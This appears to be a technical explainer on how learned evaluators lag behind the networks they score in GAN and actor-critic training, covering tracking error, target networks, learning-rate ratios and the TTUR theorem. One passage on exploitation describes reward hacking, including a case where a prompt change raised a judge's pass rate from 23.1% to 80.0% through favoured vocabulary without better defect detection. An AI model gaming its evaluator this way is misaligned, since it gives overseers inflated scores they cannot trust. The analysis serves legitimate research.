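# Timescale separation and lagged evaluators in GAN and actor-critic training

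## Learned evaluators and the ways they can fall behind

In generative adversarial networks (GANs) and actor-critic methods, one neural network learns from scores given by a second network that is still learning itself. GANs produce synthetic data, most often images. Actor-critic methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The second network is the evaluator. The first is the generator in a GAN and the policy, or actor, in an actor-critic method. Training adjusts the first network's parameters to improve the scores it gets from the evaluator.

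Pfau and Vinyals (2016) point out in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* that the discriminator (the evaluator in a GAN) receives real data and the critic (the evaluator in an actor-critic method) receives rewards. The other network, the generator or actor, learns only from the evaluator's error signal. An evaluator that has not adjusted to the latest change in that network can therefore push it in the wrong direction. The training schedule determines how fast and how often each network changes, and therefore how far behind the evaluator can fall.

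### The two training loops

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN loop. A generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). A discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs the probability that x came from the real data. Both networks work on one quantity:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real samples and the second over noise. Training updates the discriminator's parameters w to raise V and the generator's parameters θ to lower it, with the generator's gradient passing back through D. In practice the generator often maximizes log D(G(z)) instead, because early in training the discriminator rejects generated samples so confidently that the original second term is almost flat and gives the generator little gradient.

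The original GAN algorithm alternates k gradient steps for the discriminator with one for the generator, G. Training the discriminator to completion before every generator step would take too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1 in their experiments and relied on the discriminator staying near its optimum "so long as G changes slowly enough".

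For the actor-critic loop, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, give a compact version, the algorithm DDPG. In state s the actor μ picks an action μ(s), and the environment answers with a reward r and a next state s′. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the return, which is the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and obeying the policy from then on. A discount factor γ, below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The two objectives are:

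Critic: minimise E[(Q(s, a) − y)²], where y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))

Actor: maximise E[Q(s, μ(s))]

The actor's update uses the chain rule to multiply the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action by the slope of the action with respect to the policy's parameters.

DDPG computes the critic's training target y from one observed reward and the critic's own estimate of the rewards that follow from the next state, s′. This method, called bootstrapping, lets the critic learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to end. However, an error in the estimate at s′ becomes an error in the target at s, and the target shifts whenever the actor or the critic changes. A Monte Carlo target instead sums the rewards that the policy collected up to the end of the episode. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) use Monte Carlo targets to analyze PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, in *A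 Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They note that bootstrapped targets would require a further bound on the error in the target. A GAN discriminator doesn't need bootstrapping, because the training program knows which samples are real.

Some actor-critic methods rely less on the critic. They estimate returns from real episodes and subtract the critic's value only as a baseline, to reduce noise. The policy gradient then stays unbiased however bad the critic is, as Pfau and Vinyals note, so a lagging critic only makes the updates noisier. DDPG lacks this protection because it trains the policy to maximize the critic's output.

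The two evaluators also differ in whether the actor can influence the reward. Pfau and Vinyals recast the GAN as an actor-critic problem in which the environment randomly shows either a real image or one from the actor, and gives a reward of 1 for the real one. The actor, which is the generator, cannot change that reward. When its score rises, the discriminator soon learns to give lower scores to the kind of images it has just moved towards. In ordinary control, a better action earns more reward, so a correct critic keeps rating it highly.

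### Best response, tracking error and exploitation

The evaluator's best response to a generator or policy with parameters θ is the set of parameters the evaluator would reach if it trained to convergence while θ stayed fixed. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) write it as λ(θ) in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*; other authors write w\*(θ) or y\*(x). For a GAN with unlimited capacity, Goodfellow and colleagues derived the exact best response, D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data and p_G are the densities of the real data and the generator's output. When the generator matches the data, D(x) = 1/2 everywhere.

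Tracking error is the distance between the current evaluator and its best response, ‖w − λ(θ)‖. (Su and colleagues use the square of this distance.) An evaluator update normally shrinks this error, but a policy update moves λ(θ) and so tends to increase it again. In *On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) study the general case, in which one optimum depends on another. Their algorithm keeps the inner variable from the previous round, updates it with a single gradient step, and relies on the best response having moved only a little in the meantime.

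Tracking error is hard to measure because λ(θ) is unknown during an ordinary run. A large network can also produce the same scores from quite different parameters, so a large distance between parameters need not mean a large difference in scores. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a single selected optimum that moves at most in proportion to the change in the policy.

Exploitation occurs when training uses the evaluator's errors to raise the score of the generator or policy without improving its true quality. Language-model researchers usually call this reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) requires true quality to fall, while Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also counts cases where the score rises and quality stays flat. In a production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised a judge's pass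 rate for written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The wider definition covers this case, which an auditor would want to catch.

In actor-critic training, a critic that overrates a poor action can draw the policy towards that action, so that the next policy update reinforces the mistake (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018, *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to "illusory high-value actions".

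A gap between score and quality does not prove that training has exploited the judge. Wahi points out that a judge adding the same constant to every score still ranks all outputs correctly, so training cannot exploit the error. When the judge is also changing, the generator's score can rise merely because the discriminator has got worse, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same evaluator. Quality needs a measure that played no part in training. For images, the common choice is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced and which is lower when generated images are closer to real ones. For a policy, it is the return collected in test episodes.

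*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The policy is one number θ between −1 and 1, and the true reward is −θ²/5, so the best policy is θ = 0. The critic is a straight line through the origin, wθ, and it learns only from the reward at the current θ, so its best response is w = −θ/5. If the actor starts at θ = −1 with a fully fitted critic, w = 0.2, and the critic is then no longer updated, the actor maximizes 0.2θ and θ rises. This does no harm until θ = 0, since the score and the true reward both rise from −0.2 to 0. After that, the actor exploits the outdated critic, and the score keeps rising at the same rate, to 0.2 at θ = 1, while the true reward falls back to −0.2. The score alone therefore doesn't show where the exploitation begins.

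A critic refitted at θ = 0.5 would have w = −0.1 and would reverse the actor's direction, while the frozen critic has a tracking error of 0.3 at that point. The refitted critic matches the reward exactly at θ = 0.5, but its slope there is −0.1 and the true slope is −0.2. An evaluator with no tracking error can therefore still predict poorly how the reward changes when the policy moves.

### Three kinds of lag

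The literature uses "slow" in several senses. In Heusel and colleagues' account, the slow network is typically the generator, and its slowness helps the discriminator keep up. In DDPG, the slow networks are copies of the critic and actor that supply the critic's targets, and their slowness makes those targets lag. An evaluator can fall behind in three ways, and all three can occur in the same run.

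Parameter lag, the simplest case, occurs when training has not yet fitted the evaluator to the current generator or policy. For example, a discriminator may have had only one gradient step since the generator began producing a new kind of face. Tracking error measures this lag.

Target lag arises when the critic's training targets come from an old copy of the networks. Lillicrap and colleagues compute these targets from target networks, whose weights move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current weights at each update (Polyak averaging). Fujimoto and colleagues use τ = 0.005 in their experiments, so each update closes 0.5% of the remaining gap. A critic can fit such targets perfectly and still reflect earlier versions of the networks. Pfau and Vinyals consider target networks inapplicable to GANs because a discriminator does not bootstrap, meaning that its training targets do not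 depend on its own estimates.

Data lag occurs when the evaluator trains on the output of earlier policies. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) introduce it deliberately in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They train a student language model to imitate a teacher, using a discriminator that learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's. In their main configuration, half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of earlier comparisons, while the student's update uses only fresh responses. This division is common. Pfau and Vinyals explain that the evaluator can still learn from old samples, but old gradients are no use to the actor because they belong to actions it no longer takes.

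Old samples affect a discriminator and a critic differently. In the setting of Ma and colleagues, the ideal discriminator score is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The ratio is the teacher's probability of a response divided by its probability among the student samples in the training batch, so the ideal score changes when those samples change. In their illustration, the teacher gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current student does the reverse, so the ideal scores of A and B differ by 2.77. If half the student samples are instead older responses, split evenly between A and B, the difference falls to 2.01. More training on this mixture will not bring the difference back to 2.77, because 2.01 is the ideal value for the mixture.

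A critic like DDPG's is less exposed to problems from old data. The outcome of an action in a given state depends on the environment and the policy's later choices, not on which policy picked the action, so old transitions remain valid evidence. They do affect where the critic is accurate, because training on a buffer full of old behaviour uses the critic's capacity on states and actions that may no longer occur under the current policy.

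### The settings that control each lag

Six settings of a training schedule act on these lags. The table gives the direct effect of each one.

| Setting | Network it slows | Lag it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two learning rates, one per network | Whichever has the lower rate | Parameter lag: a lower rate for the generator or policy reduces it, a lower rate for the evaluator increases it |
| Update ratio: evaluator updates per generator or policy update | The generator or policy, relative to the evaluator | Parameter lag: a higher ratio reduces it |
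| Policy delay d: one actor update per d critic updates | The actor | Parameter lag: a larger d reduces it. Target lag also grows if the target copies wait for the actor's turn |
| Target rate τ | The target copy of the critic, and of the actor where there is one | Target lag: a smaller τ increases it |
| Age of stored samples: buffer size, or share of old samples per batch | Neither network directly; the evaluator's training data change more slowly | Data lag: older samples increase it |
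| Interval between judge refreshes | The evaluator, which stands still in between | Parameter lag: a longer interval increases it. The data behind the judge's last fit age as well |

The update ratio and the policy delay d both set the number of evaluator updates per generator or actor update, but usually with different budgets held fixed. Raising the ratio adds evaluator updates to each generator step, while raising d reduces the number of actor updates in an algorithm that trains the critic once per environment step. TD3 (Fujimoto et al.) updates its target copies only when it updates the actor, so raising d reduces the critic's lag behind the actor but increases the target copies' lag behind the critic. TD3's replay buffer keeps the agent's entire history, so after a million steps it includes samples a million steps old.

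Anyone who sets or audits such a schedule has to decide which of these lags are wanted and which are faults. In convergence arguments such as the one behind the two time-scale update rule (TTUR), which gives the discriminator and generator separate learning rates, parameter lag is an error to keep small. Target lag and data lag are often deliberate, since target lag steadies the critic's targets and data lag keeps old failures in the discriminator's training set. A frozen judge is a deliberate form of parameter lag, and its merits are disputed. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) directly compares a frozen judge with a discriminator that keeps training alongside the student.

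A thought experiment can separate an evaluator's lag from its other faults. If the policy were held fixed while the evaluator, its target copies and its stored samples caught up, any change in the scores for the same outputs would be due to lag. Any remaining error would come from the evaluator's capacity, data or objective, and reducing the lag with a different schedule would not remove it. Whether the lag did harm cannot be determined from the size of a setting, because it depends on whether true quality was rising along with the score while the evaluator was behind.

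## Calculating how far an evaluator trails the policy

A schedule's settings can be used to estimate how large the lag is, but not to determine whether it does harm. A model that replaces each network with a single number is enough to calculate parameter lag and target lag, and to show the drawbacks of reducing each.

### The gap the policy faces

Let the evaluator be a number w and its best response a number λ. Each policy update adds a constant v to λ. Each evaluator update moves w a fraction b of the way towards λ, which multiplies the gap λ − w by 1 − b. The evaluator makes k updates before each policy update.

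Call the gap g at the moment when the policy uses the evaluator. The policy then moves, which widens the gap to g + v, and the next k evaluator updates shrink it again:

next g = (1 − b)^k · (g + v)

The gap settles where one cycle leaves it unchanged. Setting both sides equal to g and solving gives

g = (1 − b)^k · v / (1 − (1 − b)^k)

With b = 0.1 and one evaluator update per policy update, the gap settles at 9v, so the evaluator fits the policy of nine updates ago. Five evaluator updates per policy update reduce the gap to about 1.44v, and ten reduce it to about 0.54v. With b = 0.5 and one evaluator update per policy update, the gap is v.

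A run that starts with a fully fitted evaluator takes some time to fall this far behind. At b = 0.1 and k = 1, the gap is 5.9v after ten policy updates and 8.6v after thirty. For moves of a given size, steady motion produces the largest gap, so a policy that circles can be easier to follow than one that improves steadily. If each move went up or down at random, the typical (root-mean-square) gap would be about 2.1v, and if the moves strictly alternated, it would be only 0.47v.

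Slowing the policy has much the same effect as adding evaluator updates. If each policy step is a fifth as large and k stays at 1, the gap is 9v/5 = 1.8v, compared with 1.44v for five evaluator updates per full-sized step. Both schedules use the same number of evaluator updates for the same distance the policy moves. Five updates per full-sized step leave a slightly smaller gap because the evaluator makes all five before the policy uses it again.

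The fraction b depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the learning rate. In the tracking bounds of Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, the learning rate η is multiplied by μ, a lower limit on the curvature. For a quadratic loss, b equals the learning rate times the curvature. A rate of 0.01 gives b = 0.1 where the curvature is 10 and b = 0.01 where it is 1, and the settled gap in the flatter direction is 99v. One evaluator can therefore be nearly up to date in some directions and far behind in others. The size of v is also hard to determine from a configuration file, because it depends on how strongly the best response reacts to a change in the policy. Heusel and colleagues warn that learning rates do not directly determine how much one network disturbs the other, and that the discriminator may stay nearly undisturbed even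 when the generator has the higher rate.

### Lag against noise

So far a larger b looks like pure gain. The cost appears once the evaluator learns from finite batches. Suppose that each update aims at λ plus a random error with variance σ², independent from one update to the next. An update keeps a share 1 − b of the old error in w and adds a share b of the new one, so the variance V of w around its average path obeys

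next V = (1 − b)² · V + b² · σ²

The variance settles at V = bσ²/(2 − b), which is about 0.053σ² at b = 0.1 and 0.33σ² at b = 0.5. It does not depend on the number of updates k. The average squared error is the square of the lag plus V, and the table gives it for a fast policy and a slow one.

| b | k | Lag | Noise variance | Squared error if v = 0.1σ | Squared error if v = 0.01σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
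| 0.1 | 1 | 9v | 0.053σ² | 0.863σ² | 0.061σ² |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.44v | 0.053σ² | 0.073σ² | 0.053σ² |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.54v | 0.053σ² | 0.055σ² | 0.053σ² |
| 0.5 | 1 | v | 0.33σ² | 0.343σ² | 0.333σ² |

More updates and a higher rate both reduce the lag, but only the higher rate increases the noise. Multiplying the rate by five lowers the squared error from 0.863σ² to 0.343σ² when the policy moves fast, but makes the error more than five times larger when the policy moves slowly. Five updates at the original rate give a lower error than the fivefold rate in both cases. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) reports the same ordering in a real image generator, though it does not test whether noise was the reason.

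Extra updates help because they use extra samples. Five updates on five fresh batches use five times as much data as one update. If a single update at b = 0.5 used all five batches at once, its noise variance would fall to 0.067σ², close to the 0.053σ² of five small updates, and its lag would be v. *How to Scale Your EMA* (Busbridge, Ramapuram et al., 2023) restates the known scaling rule that applies here: several small gradient steps roughly match one step with the learning rate and batch size both multiplied by the number of steps, as long as the gradient changes little between steps. If the evaluator instead makes its five updates on the same batch, the lag is still 1.44v but the variance rises to 0.26σ². An auditor who finds a high update ratio should therefore check whether each update draws new data.

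Averaging also removes less noise when successive samples are correlated, as consecutive steps of one episode are. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) derives the long-run variance for noise whose correlation is multiplied by a constant χ at each step. With χ = 0, the formula reduces to the one above. At b = 0.1, raising χ from 0 to 0.5 increases the variance from 0.053σ² to 0.14σ².

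The best rate balances the two errors. Cutler and colleagues bound the long-run squared error, up to a constant factor, by ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)², where Δ is the distance the target moves per step. The first term is noise, which grows with the learning rate, and the second is lag, which shrinks as the rate rises. The rate that minimises the sum is proportional to Δ^(2/3), so if the target moves eight times as fast, the best rate is four times as high, provided the updates remain stable at that rate. In the one-number model with k = 1, the best b is about 0.07 for v = 0.01σ and 0.28 for v = 0.1σ. If the evaluator starts far from its target, Cutler and colleagues find it faster to begin with a high rate and lower it in stages to the best one.

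Better averaging of the same samples would not remove the trade-off. For a scalar target with independent Gaussian noise, Khodadadian proves that, over a range of target speeds, no method can beat a well-chosen constant step size by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This holds even for methods that also use later observations.

When the target moves because the policy is learning at rate β, the lag depends mainly on the ratio of β to the evaluator's learning rate α. *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (Lamouri, Baudry and Gast, 2026) studies a fast variable with rate α that tracks a slow one with rate β, and bounds the squared tracking error by a quantity of order α + β²/α². Halving both rates halves the noise term, α, and leaves the lag term, β²/α², unchanged. In the one-number model, halving both b and the size of each move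 changes the lag only slightly, from 9v at b = 0.1 to 19 half-sized moves, or 9.5v, at b = 0.05. Lowering every learning rate by the same factor therefore gives a less noisy evaluator that is about as far behind.

To keep the lag term below the noise term, β has to be at most about α^(3/2). Ignoring constants, the ratio α/β must then be at least 10 at α = 0.01 and at least 100 at α = 0.0001, so no single ratio suits every run.

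*Non-Expansive Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Sarkar and Aggarwal, 2026) gives worked examples in which both terms occur, so neither is just slack in the proofs. It also shows that the gap generally causes a proportional error in the update of the slow variable, here the policy. A correction using derivatives of both updates can make this error proportional to the square of the gap, but ordinary GAN and actor-critic training does not compute those derivatives.

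### The extra lag of a target copy

A target network adds a second follower behind the first. Let the evaluator move by m at every update, and let the copy then close a fraction τ of its distance to the evaluator. If the copy trails by h after one update, it trails by (1 − τ)(h + m) after the next. The distance settles at

h = (1 − τ)/τ · m

The copy is a weighted mean of all past evaluators. At τ = 0.005, their mean age is 199 updates, which is how far the copy trails an evaluator that drifts steadily. After a sudden change, the figure to use is the half-life, which is the number of updates the copy takes to close half of the gap. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) gives the standard formula for the half-life of any such average, −log 2 / log(1 − τ), which yields about 138 updates here. The most recent 138 evaluators carry about half of the weight in the mean.

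The copy lags, but it is much less noisy than the evaluator. For an evaluator with b = 0.1 whose targets do not depend on the copy, Khodadadian's formula for correlated noise gives the copy a variance of 0.0024σ², about 1/22 of the evaluator's. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) describes the same tradeoff in language-model fine-tuning, where averaging weights smooths the training curve but makes it lag because the average includes old weights.

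Some algorithms update the copy only on every second critic step, as TD3 does with τ = 0.005. The critic then moves by 2m between copy updates, so the copy trails by 398m just after it updates and by 400m just before the next update. The half-life is still 138 copy updates, which now take about 277 critic steps. If a configuration lists only τ, a reader who assumes the copy updates at every critic step will calculate half the true lag. Busbridge and colleagues' rule for changing the update interval raises 1 − τ to the power of the number of updates that one update replaces. Here one update replaces two, and 0.995² is about 0.990, so the copy needs τ of about 0.01 to keep the original half-life in critic steps.

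These figures measure how far the copy trails the critic. When the critic bootstraps, it also falls further behind the true value, because old estimates enter its targets. In a task with one state and a discount factor γ, the critic's target is the reward plus γ times its current estimate. This target lies only a fraction 1 − γ of the way from the current estimate to the true value, so each update closes a fraction b(1 − γ) of the gap instead of b. With b = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and no target copy, the critic settles 999v behind the true value, compared with 9v for a discriminator or a critic with Monte Carlo targets. If the targets come from a copy with τ = 0.005, the critic settles about 20,700v behind.

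A gap that large takes tens of thousands of updates in one direction to build up, and real tasks have many states, some of them close to rewards that the critic observes directly. The example still shows why 138 updates should not be taken as the time a critic needs to adjust to a new policy.

### What the model leaves out

The model fixes v in advance, but in training the evaluator's errors affect where the policy goes next. Suppose that each policy update moves the best response away from the evaluator by c times the current gap. One cycle then multiplies the gap by (1 + c)(1 − b)^k, so the gap either shrinks to zero or grows without limit, rather than settling at a constant lag. With b = 0.1, the gap grows once c exceeds 0.11 for k = 1, but only once c exceeds 0.69 for k = 5, so extra evaluator updates can determine whether training is stable.

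Feedback does not always have such a drastic effect. Its effect depends on whether the policy's steps grow with the evaluator's error. Lamouri and colleagues simulate a slow variable that moves away from the variable tracking it in steps of almost constant size, and the squared gap is essentially β²/α², as the simple model predicts. Cutler and colleagues extend their bounds to data that change in response to the learner's decisions, but under conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium to track.

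The calculation also assumes a single best response that moves smoothly. Khodadadian and Lamouri and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the tracker's average update always pulls it towards a single point. Heusel and colleagues make the weaker assumption that, for each fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a local optimum λ(θ) that shifts at most in proportion to the change in the generator.

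In a GAN, the discriminator may have no single optimum to follow. If it can separate real from generated samples perfectly, its loss keeps falling as its outputs grow more extreme, and no finite set of parameters is best. If it is constant over some regions, the curvature there is zero, so b = 0 and nothing pulls it towards a particular optimum. Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which adds curvature. Where a network has several local optima, a small policy change can remove the one the evaluator was following, making the gap jump by far more than v.

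Finally, a network of limited capacity may never reach the correct scores, however long it trains. In *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, Lee and He (2019) analyse a critic that is a weighted sum of fixed features, together with a slowly averaged target copy. They prove the critic and the copy converge to the same weights when the policy is fixed. Those weights solve a version of the problem restricted to what the features can express, and generally do not give the true values.

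Bootstrapping can enlarge such an error. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if a critic misses its target by some residual at each step, it learns the true return minus the discounted sum of all future residuals. With γ = 0.99, a constant residual of 0.01 shifts the estimate by 1. In the one-number model, that error would remain even when v = 0.

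## Choosing separate learning rates for discriminator and generator

Most GAN code accepts a separate learning rate for each network, so adjusting these rates is the easiest way to change parameter lag. Heusel and colleagues proposed TTUR, which sets the two rates separately, and proved that training under it converges. The proof requires the discriminator to become ever faster relative to the generator, but their experiments used different schedules, and the better run in each comparison had a lower ratio of discriminator movement to generator movement.

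### The theorem and its assumptions

At step n, TTUR updates the discriminator's parameters w and the generator's parameters θ as follows:

next w = w + b(n) · (g(θ, w) + noise)

next θ = θ + a(n) · (h(θ, w) + noise)

Here g is the direction that lowers the discriminator's loss, h is the direction that lowers the generator's, and the noise comes from training on small batches. The learning rates are b(n) and a(n), so b(n) is not the fraction b of the one-number model. The two losses need not be exact opposites, which lets the rule cover the generator loss that most people use in practice. The proof rests on five assumptions:

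- A1: The gradients g and h change at most in proportion to a change in the parameters. Networks with smooth activation functions can satisfy this, but networks built from the popular ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, do not.
- A2: Each learning rate shrinks towards zero, slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The generator's rate shrinks faster, so that a(n)/b(n) goes to zero. The usual notation is a(n) = o(b(n)).
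- A3: The noise averages zero, whatever has happened before, and its variance is bounded.
- A4: For every fixed generator θ, the discriminator settles at a local optimum λ(θ), which moves at most in proportion to a change in θ. A generator that always faces λ(θ) also settles at a local optimum, θ\*.
- A5: The parameters of both networks stay bounded.

A theorem that Vivek Borkar published in 1997 then implies that training converges to the pair θ\*, λ(θ\*) with probability 1, if it starts close enough. The proof uses the fact that the generator changes much more slowly than the discriminator. Over a short stretch of training, the generator hardly changes, so the discriminator approaches λ(θ) as if θ were fixed. Over the much longer stretch in which the generator changes noticeably, the discriminator stays close to λ(θ), so the generator follows the path it would take against a fully trained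 discriminator, which ends at θ\*. The two conditions on the sums in A2 ensure that the parameters can move as far as they need to and that the accumulated noise dies away.

The one-number model leads to the same conclusion, since its lag is roughly proportional to a(n)/b(n) and vanishes if that ratio goes to zero.

A discriminator rate of b(n) = 1/n^0.6 and a generator rate of a(n) = 1/n satisfy A2. The discriminator's rate is then 100 times the generator's after 100,000 steps and about 250 times after a million. Practitioners tend to keep the ratio constant instead, by fixing both rates or lowering them together. A reviewer of Heusel and colleagues for the 2017 NIPS conference objected that A2 "is clearly not true in experiments", where the discriminator's rate was only a constant multiple of the generator's. The theorem does not apply to constant rates. For these, the bound of Lamouri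 and colleagues suggests that, under similar assumptions, the evaluator hovers around its best response at a distance set by the noise and the rate ratio.

Heusel and colleagues extend their result to Adam, the optimizer in their experiments, by showing that it behaves like a heavy ball rolling with friction. The extended result still requires the ratio of the two learning rates to go to zero.

The same reviewer noticed that the assumptions treat the two networks alike, so the theorem would also hold with the generator as the fast network. The solution would be different, however, because a generator that fully adapts to a fixed discriminator does best by producing only the image that this discriminator scores highest. Only a fast discriminator pushes the generator to match the whole range of the data.

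### What the experiments compared

Heusel and colleagues first tried unequal learning rates on a problem with two variables, f(x, y) = (1 + x²)(100 − y²), in which x minimizes f, y maximizes it and the solution is x = y = 0. Training diverged when both rates were 0.01 and converged slowly when both were 0.001. It converged fastest with a rate of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y.

Unequal rates help in this example because they compensate for unequal curvature, which near the solution is 200 in x and 2 in y. The successful pair of rates closes 2% of the remaining distance per step in both variables. Equal rates of 0.01 multiply x by about −1 at each step, so it keeps jumping from side to side, and equal rates of 0.001 close only 0.2% of the distance in y per step. This is a good reason to tune the rates separately, but it is unrelated to keeping an evaluator up to date, because the best y is 0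 whatever x is.

The image experiments used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and WGAN-GP. WGAN-GP trains its discriminator to estimate a distance between the real and generated distributions, and adds a penalty that keeps the discriminator's slope near 1. The table gives the best FID for each dataset, with learning rates in units of 0.00001. The "speed ratio" is the discriminator's learning rate times its updates per generator step, divided by the generator's learning rate.

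| Model and dataset | TTUR rates: discriminator, generator | Baseline rate for both | Speed ratio: TTUR, baseline | FID: TTUR, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 1, 50 | 50 | 0.02, 1 | 12.5, 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 10, 50 | 10 | 0.2, 1 | 36.9, 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN | 1, 10 | 5 | 0.1, 1 | 12.5, 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN Bedrooms | 1, 10 | 5 | 0.1, 1 | 57.5, 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 30, 10 | 10, with five discriminator updates | 3, 5 | 24.8, 29.3 |
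| WGAN-GP, LSUN Bedrooms | 30, 10 | 10, with five discriminator updates | 3, 5 | 9.5, 20.5 |

TTUR has the lower FID in every row, but the CelebA and SVHN rows contain the same pair of scores. CelebA consists of celebrity faces and SVHN of photographed house numbers, so a copying error is more likely than a coincidence to three digits in both columns. Neither row is safe to quote as a measured gain until someone reruns the experiments. In the other two DCGAN rows, TTUR's FID is lower by 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and by 12.9 on LSUN Bedrooms.

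In all four DCGAN runs, the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's. On CelebA, both methods use the same generator rate, and TTUR differs only in making the discriminator's rate fifty times lower. These runs improved, but their rates were not set to keep the discriminator closer to its best response.

The WGAN-GP runs look closer to the theory because the discriminator's learning rate was three times the generator's. However, the "one time-scale" baseline already separated the networks by making five discriminator updates per generator step, while TTUR made one. Adam moves each parameter by an amount close to the learning rate when successive gradients agree, so the speed ratio is a rough guide to relative movement. By that measure, the discriminator was faster relative to the generator in the baseline than in TTUR. The same holds for a WGAN-GP that generated text,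 where the baseline made ten discriminator updates per generator step. In that experiment, TTUR reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.35 on four-character sequences and from 0.77 to 0.74 on six-character sequences.

The comparison with WGAN-GP also used elapsed time. TTUR makes one discriminator update per generator step instead of five, so it completes more generator steps in the same time, which may explain much of its lead. A reviewer of Heusel et al. asked for results by generator step as well, to separate this effect from any gain per step. Elapsed time is still the relevant comparison for someone with a fixed computing budget.

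The experiments better support a weaker claim, that the two rates are worth tuning separately. For each DCGAN dataset, Heusel and colleagues also ran the baseline with both networks at TTUR's lower rate and with both at its higher rate. TTUR, which used one rate for each network, reached a lower FID than either baseline. They ran each setting eight times, and TTUR's results varied less between runs. On CelebA and LSUN Bedrooms, all the equal-rate runs eventually diverged.

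The comparison favours TTUR in one way, because two learning rates allow many more combinations than one, and the experiments used FID both to choose the rates and stopping point and to report the results. This could explain a gap as small as the one on CIFAR-10, but hardly the larger one on LSUN Bedrooms.

### Can a generator with the higher rate still be the slow network?

Heusel and colleagues defend the DCGAN learning rates in an appendix, where they warn that a generator with the higher rate may still disturb the discriminator very little. They argue that the effect also depends on the loss function, the size of the error signal that reaches the generator, the generator's architecture and the difficulty of its task. As evidence, they cite a DCGAN run on CelebA in which the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose, even though both networks had the same rate. They conclude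 that the two rates should be searched independently.

The ratio of the learning rates does not measure timescale separation, as the example with curvatures of 200 and 2 shows. Part of the argument for this is weaker under Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so a small error signal produces steps about as large as a big one. The architecture still matters, because the same change in parameters can alter the images a lot in one network and hardly at all in another.

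The defence also makes the experiments much weaker evidence for the theorem. If a generator with fifty times the discriminator's learning rate can count as the slow network, then no pair of rates could conflict with the theory, and an improvement under some pair cannot confirm it. Settling this would require measuring the lag directly, for example by training a copy of the discriminator against a fixed generator until it catches up, at several points in a run. FID cannot replace this test because it measures only image quality.

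There is another gap between the defence and the theorem, because the ratio a(n)/b(n) never fell in these runs. Under A2, a constant factor of fifty in the wrong direction would do no harm if the ratio later fell to zero.

### A GAN in which no ratio works

A4 is a condition on the networks and the loss, so no choice of learning rates can make it true. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a very small GAN that violates it, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator produces a single point θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = wx, with a high output meaning "generated". With the original GAN loss, the quantity that the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes is

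L = −log(1 + e^(−wθ)) − log 2

If the generator stays at any θ above 0, L keeps rising as w grows, so the discriminator has no finite best response. The same is true if θ is below 0, except that L keeps rising as w decreases. At θ = 0, every w is equally good. The discriminator therefore has no best-response function λ(θ) to track.

The only equilibrium is θ = w = 0, and training circles around it. Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator, w = 0. The discriminator's slope grows and pushes the generator towards 0. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The slope then shrinks to zero as the generator moves to θ = −1, and afterwards grows in the opposite direction. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with equal rates and infinitely small steps, θ² + w² never changes, so the pair stays on its circle.

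Unequal rates only change the shape of the orbit. Let κ be the discriminator's learning rate divided by the generator's. Near the equilibrium, and with time measured by the generator's learning rate, the two variables change as

dθ/dt = −w/2

dw/dt = κθ/2

The system's eigenvalues determine whether it settles. Disturbances shrink if the real part is negative and grow if it is positive, while a nonzero imaginary part makes the variables rotate. Here the eigenvalues are ±i√κ/2, so the real part is zero for every κ. The quantity κθ² + w² stays constant, which turns the circle into an ellipse. With κ = 100 and the same start, w is 10 when the generator crosses 0, compared with 1 for equal rates. A faster discriminator therefore pushes the generator harder as it crosses the correct value, and the generator still swings to −1. Mescheder and colleagues tried TTUR on the Dirac-GAN and found that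 it did not help.

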